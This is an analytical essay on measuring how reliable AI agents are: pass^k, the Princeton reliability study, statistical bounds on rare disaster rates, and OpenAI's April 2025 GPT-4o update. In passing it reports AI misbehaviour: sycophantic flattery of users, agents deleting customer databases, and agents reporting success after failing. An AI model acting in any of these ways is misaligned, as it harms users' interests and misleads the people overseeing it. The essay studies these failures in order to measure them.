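Some evidence suggests that warnings about rare disasters have less effect after people have had safe experience. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) asked people to choose 100 times between a certain 10 cents and a button that usually paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing them $15. Some received a warning with these odds at the start and others after 50 choices. Over the last 50 choices, when both groups had the same information, those warned late took the risk 19% more often. Pressing the risky button wasn't a mistake,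 since it paid slightly more on average, but the timing of the warning shouldn't have affected how often people pressed it. The difference was only marginally significant in this experiment, the first of five, but the researchers found the effect across the series. Vendors may therefore influence customers more by warning them when they install an agent than by sending the same warning after six months without a serious failure.

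Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, also told people the full odds in a game that groups of four played repeatedly. One option usually gained 2 points but lost 19 about one time in ten. A more cautious option was better on average whatever the other players did, yet players chose the first 62% of the time. The researchers also recall that in the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a front panel they could detach to deter thieves, and that within two weeks most had stopped detaching it.

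*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) found that people take a rare bad outcome only somewhat more seriously when it is also memorable, as a lost database is. People risked a 10% chance of a large loss in 79% of choices when it was the worst outcome in the whole experiment. They took the risk 91% of the time in a comparable problem whose rare bad outcome was not extreme. Unlike the customer with six clean months, both groups had seen the outcomes many times by then.

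Supervising an agent is like detaching the radio panel. Suppose that checking each run costs the customer $1 in time and stops 90% of disasters. The check saves an expected $4.50, which clearly justifies it and makes the agent worth using. But over six months the customer would spend $6,000 on checks, with about a 90% chance that there was no disaster to stop, so the checks would look like a waste. Experienced Claude Code users do approve actions automatically more often, although they also interrupt more, and some may have learned which tasks are safe.

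Even a customer who reasons perfectly can't learn much about a 1-in-50,000 risk from 6,000 runs. This seriously weakens the argument that customers will discipline vendors, because most will have no bad experience to act on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, partly because the update had received good ratings. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive acts.

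During training, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, which made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers users had liked. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI ran a comparison test with a small number of users and looked at aggregate measures such as ratings and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good too.

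Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had no release test for sycophancy that could have resolved their doubts. It relied on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when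 comparison tests look good.

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that average ratings can mislead a vendor. Users rated single answers, and a flattering answer can please someone at the time but still be bad for them. The case is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because GPT-4o was a chat model and the fault was widespread. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI noticed the fault within a weekend. An agent that deletes one customer's database in 50,000 runs could pass the same comparison test, and users might report nothing unusual the following weekend.

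### What averages and complaints can still do

Averages are still useful for detecting most agent faults. If an update makes one user in 20 lower their rating by a point, a vendor can detect that with about 6,300 ratings for each version, as the earlier table shows. The vendor of a busy product could collect those quickly and withdraw the update before many people had used it. Commercial feedback should correct faults of this kind, such as slow answers, irritating questions and frequently broken code.

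The vendor can still use customer feedback to detect rare disasters if it reads individual reports instead of averaging ratings. Suppose the old version causes no disasters and every victim of the new one complains. If both versions get the same number of runs, six disasters against none would be statistically significant, because if the versions were equally risky, there would be only about a 3% chance of all six happening on the same one. A test with about 395,000 runs per version would have an 80% chance of producing at least six disasters. That is still a large test, and the vendor would have to let customers suffer the disasters, but it is about 6,000 times smaller than the test on mean ratings.

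The vendor would have to count complaints by what happened, because the total can hide rare disasters just as an average can. Suppose a million runs produce 5,000 complaints, ten of them about destroyed data. Those ten raise the total by 0.2%, too small a change to see on a chart, but a person reading the complaints would probably notice the first report of destroyed data.

Users' messages may also cover many more conversations than their ratings do. *Reading Between the Lines* used the sentiment of developers' messages to judge about 67% of conversations, while only 2% had a thumbs rating. Extremely negative messages made up only about 0.2% of turns but were among the most interesting. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was frequent in later messages of a conversation and positive feedback was rare. However, anger is a poor measure of harm, because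 a developer may swear at an agent over a missing bracket but report a lost database calmly. A vendor that reads only the angriest messages will therefore miss some of the worst failures.

Refunds also need to be reviewed individually. If a vendor refunds a $200 subscription to a customer who lost $250,000, its accounts will show the same $200 as for a customer who never got the product to work. The reason for the refund, if recorded, is more informative than the amount. Neither refunds nor complaints cover losses that customers never report to the vendor.

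## Measuring repeated success with pass^k, and what it leaves out

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent fails or how much harm the failures cause. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs may fail the same tenth of its tasks every time, or it may fail occasionally on all of them. To tell these cases apart, testers run each task several times and summarise the results with two measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that an agent succeeds on at least one of k attempts at the same task. *Pass^k*, or "pass hat k", is the probability that it succeeds on all k attempts.

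Pass@k suits work in which somebody can check the attempts and discard the bad ones, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k suits work such as issuing refunds, where every attempt takes effect. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

### Calculating pass^k

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

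C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on six of eight runs, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. The tester repeats this for every task and averages the results. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

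Squaring the observed success rate is simpler and would give 56% here, but it overestimates pass^2 on average. For example, if a task succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. If many testers each ran it twice, a quarter would see two successes, half would see one and a quarter would see none. Squaring would give them estimates of 100%, 25% and 0% respectively, which average 37.5% across all testers, while the formula above would give 100%, 0% and 0%, which average 25%.

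Each task's success rate also has to be raised to the power k before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) ÷ 2, or 58%. Raising the average to the eighth power instead gives 0.9^8, or 43%, which would be correct only if every task had a 90% success rate.

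| How often each task succeeds | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Half the tasks always, half 80% of the time | 90% | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always, one in ten never | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The further pass^8 lies above 43%, the more the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A customer can use the agent in the last row safely by not giving it the tasks it always fails. The agent in the first row needs supervision on every task, although a second attempt will usually work.

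### From τ-bench to current scores

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a customer-service test from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy and uses tools that change a database. It succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the required information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, was inconsistent. It succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so many of its failures were on tasks it could rarely or never do.

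Newer versions of the test are harder. Victor Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes new banking and voice tasks and repairs to faulty older ones. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents the banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the bank's rules and some of its own tools in 698 documents. The best average success rate was 25.5% and the best pass^4 was 13.4%. Given the necessary documents, the strongest model averaged 39.7% with a pass^4 of 26.8%, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

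More recent models do better on a different test. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and software access requests, 20 times each.

| Model | Average success | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

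GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average but differ in how consistently they complete tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed almost half of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 completed fewer than a fifth on all 20, though it completed 94% at least once.

A large k also magnifies the effect of faults in the test. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could make success impossible. If such mistakes caused 2% of runs to fail at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of about 85%.

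### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures much more than repeated success. The Princeton group, which criticised accuracy scores for treating all failures as equal, tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that includes web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times under unchanged conditions, then ran further tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately broken tools. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

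| Group | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | Outcomes still vary, and small models are often as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness (3) | How well success holds up after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but rewording still trips many of them |
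| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Overall confidence has become more accurate, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Recent models break far fewer rules |

An overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

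Part of that contrast comes from how the score works. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the lowest robustness score is 0.84 out of 1, which leaves little room for improvement. The metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It gives 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three, but it also gives 1 for five failures. The least accurate agent therefore scores higher on this metric than ten of the other fourteen, largely because its failures are so consistent. If a model goes from failing a hard task on all five runs to succeeding on four, it becomes more useful, but its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36.

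### The safety score

The safety score comes closest to measuring severe failures. GPT-4o reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules, such as an unauthorised cancellation or a wrong refund, and grades their severity. The score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a run has several violations, only the worst counts.

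Violations have become much rarer in the newest models, and most that remain are of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common kind. A customer who runs an agent thousands of times should notice this progress on everyday rule-breaking.

Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average because severe violations are rare and extreme. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Averaging its safety with its consistency would hide the danger, so they treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

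That is a sensible precaution, but the safety score is itself an average. The agent in their example would score 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 1 of every 100 runs would score 0.9975, and so would one that destroys a customer's data in 1 of every 400. Losses are capped at 1, so the worst possible loss counts only four times as much as a minor violation. A vendor that wants to compare these two agents needs the violation rate at each level of severity, which the study also plots.

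The study is also small for this purpose. The researchers dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the remaining tasks lists the faults, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy and flights on past dates. Running each of the other 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs per model under unchanged conditions. A violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of appearing in those 130.

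Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model acting as judge has its own reliability problems, and that they tried only one agent design on each benchmark. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and they set it to zero where they could. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the study suggests.

They also argue that their metrics could have exposed the weakness behind Replit's database deletion before release, for example by testing whether the agent still obeyed a ban on deletion after someone reworded it. That would work if the agent ignored the ban often enough to be caught in a few hundred runs. It probably wouldn't work for a deletion that happens once in 50,000 runs.

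### Longer tasks

Most of these tests use short tasks, but customers increasingly let agents work for longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. With three attempts per task and two agent designs, they collected 23,392 runs.

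Their framework has four measures:

- The *reliability decay curve* plots pass^k against task length, although the main published curves use single attempts.
- The *variance amplification factor* compares how much success rates vary between long tasks with how much they vary between short ones.
- The *graceful degradation score* gives partial credit for the parts of a task that the agent completes.
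- The *meltdown onset point* marks when an agent's recent tool calls suddenly become disorganised.

Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The models' ranking also changed. GLM-4.5 Air was the best on short tasks, at 95%, but fourth on the longest, at 67%. The type of work mattered even more than its length. On software tasks, the partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but on document processing it hardly changed. A good score on short tasks may not carry over, so customers should test an agent on tasks like their own.

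For most of the models, success fell faster than Khanal and colleagues expected from a constant chance of error at each step. They attribute this to persistent errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But a single error can fail a run, and once a run has failed, further errors in it don't lower the success rate. If the error rate per step stays the same, clustered errors leave more runs without any errors. The faster decline fits better with long tasks having harder steps, or with agents making more mistakes as a run goes on.

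None of the four measures would identify a severe failure. The partial-credit score doesn't deduct for harm, so an agent could finish most of a task, delete an unrelated folder and keep its credit. The meltdown measure is based on the mix of tools in the last few calls, so it would miss a single delete request with no erratic tool use around it, like the one at PocketOS. It flagged 19% of the longest runs by DeepSeek V3, one of the best models in the study, and almost none of those by the weakest models.

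### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^k counts every failure equally. For example, two agents that each fail once in 1,000 runs on every task both have a pass^8 of 99.2%. The first agent's failures might all be harmless, such as a report that never arrives, while the second agent destroys data in one of every hundred failures, or once in 100,000 runs. Their pass^k is still the same for every k, because it depends only on how often they fail.

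The equivalent measure for severe failures is the probability of getting through k runs without one. If q is the disaster rate, that probability is (1 − q)^k.

| Number of runs | No failure of any kind, either agent | No severe failure, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% | 99.992% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.0% |
| 12,000 | Less than 0.001% | 89% |

A customer who makes 1,000 runs a month will almost certainly see ordinary failures within a year and will adapt to them. With the second agent, the customer also has an 11% chance of losing data that year, and couldn't infer that risk from the ordinary failures.

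Pass^k can rank a more dangerous agent above a safer one. Suppose a third agent never destroys anything, but stops and asks for help in 2% of runs, whenever it isn't sure what a command will affect. If the test counts each stop as a failure, the agent's pass^8 is 85%, compared with 99.2% for the agent that sometimes destroys data. A vendor that trained its agents to maximise this score would teach them not to stop and ask for help.

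Some dangerous runs count as successes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass because the final database is correct. Tests that compare the whole database will at least catch unwanted changes inside it, but a company that checks only whether its nightly report arrived would miss a deleted table that the report doesn't use.

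Sorting the failures by type recovers some of the lost information. Li and colleagues found that 2% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs, or about one in 150 of all its runs, mainly involved a wrong change to the records, such as updating the wrong customer. For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, it was 28% of failed runs, or more than one in five of all runs. Pass^k counts these runs the same as runs in which the agent gave up before changing anything. The counts by type are rough because each failed run received only one label. Most wrong changes to a record are also easy to reverse, but a customer can still learn more about the risk of damage from these counts than from pass^20.

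### When runs are not independent

The formula (1 − q)^k assumes that every run has the same disaster rate and that runs don't affect one another. In practice, the rate differs between customers. Suppose 1% of customers have stored an access token that lets the agent delete live data, and they have a disaster once in 1,000 runs on average, while other customers have none. The average disaster rate is again one in 100,000. If each customer does 12,000 runs, the formula predicts that 11% of customers will have at least one disaster. Only about 1% will, but each of those customers can expect about 12 if they keep using the agent after the first.

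The same effect raised pass^8 from 43% to 58% in the earlier example. When risk is concentrated in a few setups, more customers avoid failures entirely, while the rest have them repeatedly. The vendor could remove almost all of the risk by finding and fixing those few setups.

Runs can also fail together. If a vendor releases a faulty update, the risk rises for every customer at once, and a year of safe runs on the old version is weak evidence about the new one. One run can also affect a later one, for example by leaving behind a script that the later run executes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback between attempts at τ³-bench's banking tasks, and notes that this changes how to interpret pass^k. If an agent fails a task once, remembers why and then succeeds three times, its pass^4 for that task is zero, even though it may now be reliable.

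### Calculating pass^k from production runs

A customer can measure pass^k without a benchmark if its agent does some of the same jobs repeatedly. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under stated conditions, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the conditions a general-purpose agent will meet. This is less of a problem for a company that gives its agent the same three jobs every weekday, because it has far fewer conditions to list.

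Suppose a wholesaler does this and someone reviews the agent's work every Friday. Each job then runs five times between reviews, so 5 is a useful value for k. Over four weeks, the wholesaler records how many of each job's 20 runs succeeded.

| Job | Successes in 20 runs | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the sales report | 20 | 100% |
| Update supplier prices | 20 | 100% |
| Match payments to invoices | 15 | 19% |
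| Average | 18.3 | 73% |

The last column shows that the wholesaler can wait until Friday to check two of the jobs but should check the payments every day. The average success rate of 92% doesn't show this difference.

To get figures it can trust, the wholesaler has to decide beforehand what counts as success and check the result in its own systems, because an agent may report success after failing. It should start a new count whenever the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions change, and count a run as a failure if an employee had to rescue it. Each day brings different payments, so real jobs vary more than repeated test tasks, and a low score may reflect a few difficult days instead of an inconsistent agent. The wholesaler could tell which by replaying one day's job several times on a copy of the data.

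Many systems automatically retry a failed job and record only the final result, which turns the measured success rate into pass@k. With one retry, a job that works 80% of the time would appear to work 96% of the time. The retry may also repeat something the failed attempt had already done, such as paying a supplier. Each retry is another chance for a severe failure, so the log should keep every attempt.

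The wholesaler can count severe failures in the same 60 runs, but it will probably find none. It would then estimate q as zero, which makes (1 − q)^k equal to 1 and implies complete safety over any number of runs. It therefore needs an upper bound on q instead of this estimate.

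## Bounding a disaster rate from few or no observed events

The wholesaler's 60 runs without a severe failure are weak evidence of safety. An agent that destroys data in 1% of runs, on average, would have a 55% chance of completing 60 runs without doing so. The upper bound, which is the highest disaster rate that is plausible given the record, is about 5% for 60 clean runs.

### The rule of three

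As before, (1 − q)^n is the chance of n independent runs with no severe failure at a disaster rate of q. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

q ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, an agent that completes n independent runs without a disaster has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on its disaster rate. To bound the rate at one in 100,000, a vendor needs about 300,000 clean runs. The 95% describes the method's reliability, not the probability that this particular agent is safe. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

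If there have been some severe failures, the vendor finds the failure rate q at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. The number of rare failures in n runs closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = nq. After one failure, solving e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05 gives m = 4.74. After two, solving e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05 gives m = 6.30. Dividing m by n gives the upper bound on the rate.

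| Runs | No severe failures (3.00 ÷ n) | One (4.74 ÷ n) | Two (6.30 ÷ n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 160 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 1.6 million |

The vendor with three severe failures in 20,000 exposed runs estimated a rate of 1.5 per 10,000. The upper bound is 7.75 ÷ 20,000, or 3.9 per 10,000, and the matching lower bound is 0.4 per 10,000. The data are therefore consistent with rates that differ nearly tenfold.

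A bound can also show whether an agent is worth using. With the earlier figures of $4 a run and $250,000 a disaster, the customer breaks even at one disaster in 62,500 runs. Ruling out a worse rate takes about 187,000 runs without a disaster, which is more than 15 years at 1,000 runs a month.

Even a safe agent can fail such a test. An agent with a disaster rate of one in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a disaster, and one that is ten times safer still has a 26% chance of failing. The vendor could instead plan for 474,000 runs and allow one disaster, and the safer agent would then pass 92% of the time. But the vendor has to choose the plan in advance. If it plans for 300,000 runs with no disasters and extends the test only after seeing one, an agent with a rate of one in 100,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

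### What the prior contributes

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the disaster rate is below some level, but only if the analyst first states what they believed about the rate before seeing the record. That starting belief is the *prior*, and the belief after combining it with the record is the *posterior*.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, as the prior. It has two parameters, a and b. After x failures in n runs, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n and mean (a + x) ÷ (b + n). Loosely, a acts as a count of earlier failures and b as a count of earlier runs.

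Suppose three people assess the same agent. The first uses a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0). The second is an optimist who expects about one disaster in a million runs (a = 1, b = 1,000,000). The third is a pessimist who is fairly sure the rate is near one in 10,000 (a = 10, b = 100,000). Each person is 95% sure that the agent's disaster rate is no higher than the rate the table gives for them.

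| Prior | Before any runs | After 300,000 clean runs | After 3 million runs with 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | No useful bound | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 74,000 |
| Optimist | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 434,000 | 1 in 98,000 |
| Pessimist | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 61,000 |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three. After 300,000 clean runs, the optimist's bound is still 17 times lower than the pessimist's, mostly because their priors were so far apart. With thirty failures, the two bounds are within a factor of 1.6 of each other. When there are no failures, a vendor's posterior largely reflects its prior, so the vendor should publish both.

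Littlewood and Strigini show that setting both a and b close to zero does not avoid this problem when there have been no failures, because the result is no longer a valid probability distribution. With the flat prior they use instead, a system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. They admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built.

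### Runs from the same customer

The rule of three treats 300,000 runs as 300,000 separate pieces of evidence. In practice, one customer's runs tend to be safe or dangerous together. Survey statisticians adjust for such groups with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (runs per customer − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if runs from the same customer are no more alike than runs from different customers, and 1 if all of a customer's runs have the same outcome. Suppose 1,000 customers each make 300 runs and the correlation is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4, so the 300,000 runs provide as much information as about 75,000 independent runs. The upper bound rises fourfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 25,000.

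More runs from the same customers would help very little. With this correlation, 1,000 customers can never provide more evidence than 100,000 independent runs, however long they use the agent. A vendor that wants to reduce the upper bound needs more customers, preferably with different setups.

A correlation of 0.01 is strong for such a rare event, because it means that after one disaster, each of that customer's other runs has about a 1% chance of another. The earlier example, in which 1% of customers had stored a dangerous access token, has a correlation of about 0.001, which at 300 runs per customer would raise the bound by only 30%. The design effect is also a rule of thumb. If a few customers have a disaster once in 100 runs and the rest never do, the correlation is 0.01, but an exact calculation gives a bound of about one in 32,000 instead of the design effect's one in 25,000. A vendor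 with no severe failures can't measure the correlation directly, but it could check whether near misses cluster by customer.

A run's outcome can also resemble that of the run just before it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure can make another failure on the next test more likely. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing any given test would then have a 99.99% chance of passing all of them, whether there were ten or ten million.

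Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who gives this sort of correlation a 5% chance. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero. It can fall because a very long clean record is also what an assessor would see if the tests were too easy or nobody was detecting the failures. Allowing for the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference.

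The same problem affects tests that give a language model one prompt many times. Broadwater (2026) estimates failure rates this way in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* and warns that correlated responses would make the stated uncertainty too small.

### Failures nobody noticed

A record can look clean because the vendor missed the disasters. Suppose a vendor finds none in 300,000 runs, which bounds the rate of detected disasters at one in 100,000. If it misses 90% of disasters, the bound on the actual rate is only one in 10,000. If it doesn't know its miss rate, it has no bound, since it might be missing every disaster. The vendor should also leave out the most recent runs, because customers may not have discovered the damage yet.

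### When the agent changes

A clean record is weaker evidence of a low failure rate once the vendor installs a new model, adds a tool or widens the agent's permissions. One simple way to allow for this is to multiply both the old runs and the old failures by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them to the new ones. In the gamma calculation, the weighted failures go into a and the weighted runs go into b.

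Suppose the old version made 300,000 clean runs and the new one has made 50,000. Giving the old runs a weight of 0.3 leaves the vendor with the equivalent of 140,000 runs and a bound of one in 47,000. Full weight would give one in 117,000, and ignoring the old version would give one in 17,000. The weight is a judgement, so the vendor should also report the one in 17,000 figure. It can check the weight by seeing how well near misses before each past update predicted near misses afterwards. If the agent can now delete live databases and previously couldn't, the old runs could not have produced that failure and should get a weight of zero.

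A vendor's record of safe updates does not guarantee that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times in a row, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), starting from a flat prior. By the same formula, after 20 harmless updates the next would still have a 1 in 22 chance of being harmful. They also point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do to reliability.

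Confidence that a new version is better also helps less than it seems. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show that even an assessor who is certain that new software is at least as reliable as the old can be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old software as the prior for the new one and then see tests with no failures. Tests quickly expose very unreliable software, but an improvement may make such software just reliable enough to pass while it is still bad.

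Before testing, even a small doubt about the improvement can make the worst-case expected failure rate much higher than the old rate. Suppose the old rate is known to be one in 100,000 and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The highest expected rate those beliefs allow is about one in 100, because the remaining 1% of probability could all fall on an agent that fails every time. A few runs without a failure would rule out such an agent, but not one that fails once in 10,000 runs.

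Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict the next one as engineers fix faults. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight such models to 528 occasions over 51 months when a human driver took over from the software in a Waymo test car. After correcting for bias, their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next takeover. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them for rare, serious failures, because the latest change could have made the car much more dangerous without affecting the prediction until a failure occurred.

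### Comparing two versions

It takes far more data to show that a change reduced the disaster rate than to bound the rate of one version. Suppose a vendor believes that a fix halved the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. It wants an 80% chance of confirming this and a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there was none. With the same number of runs before and after the fix, a standard approximation gives the number needed in each period:

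n = (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ [2 × (√q₁ − √q₂)²]

Here q₁ is the old rate and q₂ is the new one. The vendor would need about 3.6 million runs before the change and as many after it. It would then expect about 36 severe failures in the first period and 18 in the second. Those counts typically vary by about six and four by chance, so with much less data the two periods would often look alike.

Larger improvements are easier to confirm. If the fix removed the failure entirely, about 670,000 runs in each period would be enough. With that many runs, the vendor would have an 80% chance of seeing at least five failures before the fix, and a drop from five failures to none is statistically significant. Confirming a halving would take fewer runs if the vendor knew the old rate exactly, but it would still take about 2 million with the new version.

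These tests produce a result only once all the runs are in, but the vendor needs to know sooner if an update has made the agent more dangerous. Repeating an ordinary test every week adds another chance of a false alarm each time. A *Poisson CUSUM* (cumulative sum) avoids this problem with a running score designed for repeated checks. Each week, the vendor adds the number of severe failures to the score and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the score to zero if it falls below zero. If the score reaches a threshold, the vendor raises an alarm.

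Suppose an agent makes 200,000 exposed runs a week and normally has two severe failures a week, or one in 100,000 runs. The vendor wants to detect a doubling to four a week. The standard allowance is (4 − 2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2), or about 2.9, which the vendor rounds to 3. The vendor sets the alarm threshold at 5. If the next five weeks bring 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6 failures, the scores are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the alarm is raised in the fifth week, when the score exceeds the threshold.

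With these settings, false alarms would come about once every three and a half years. Detecting a doubled rate would take about five weeks, or a million runs, on average, and a tenfold rise would almost always trigger the alarm in the first week. A fixed before-and-after test for a doubling would need about nine weeks, or 1.8 million runs, with the new version, however large the rise. The CUSUM depends on knowing the normal rate. If the normal rate were really three a week, false alarms would be much more frequent.

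### Whether operation alone can show very high reliability

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

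Growth models don't solve this problem. In one experiment, engineers removed the bugs from a program one at a time, and the failure rate fell steeply. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. For one of the priors that would make this claim believable, they calculate that the assessor must have given the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test only raised that chance from 46% to 50%. They accept that other evidence, such as a good development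 process, can raise confidence, but in their view it cannot raise it nearly enough.

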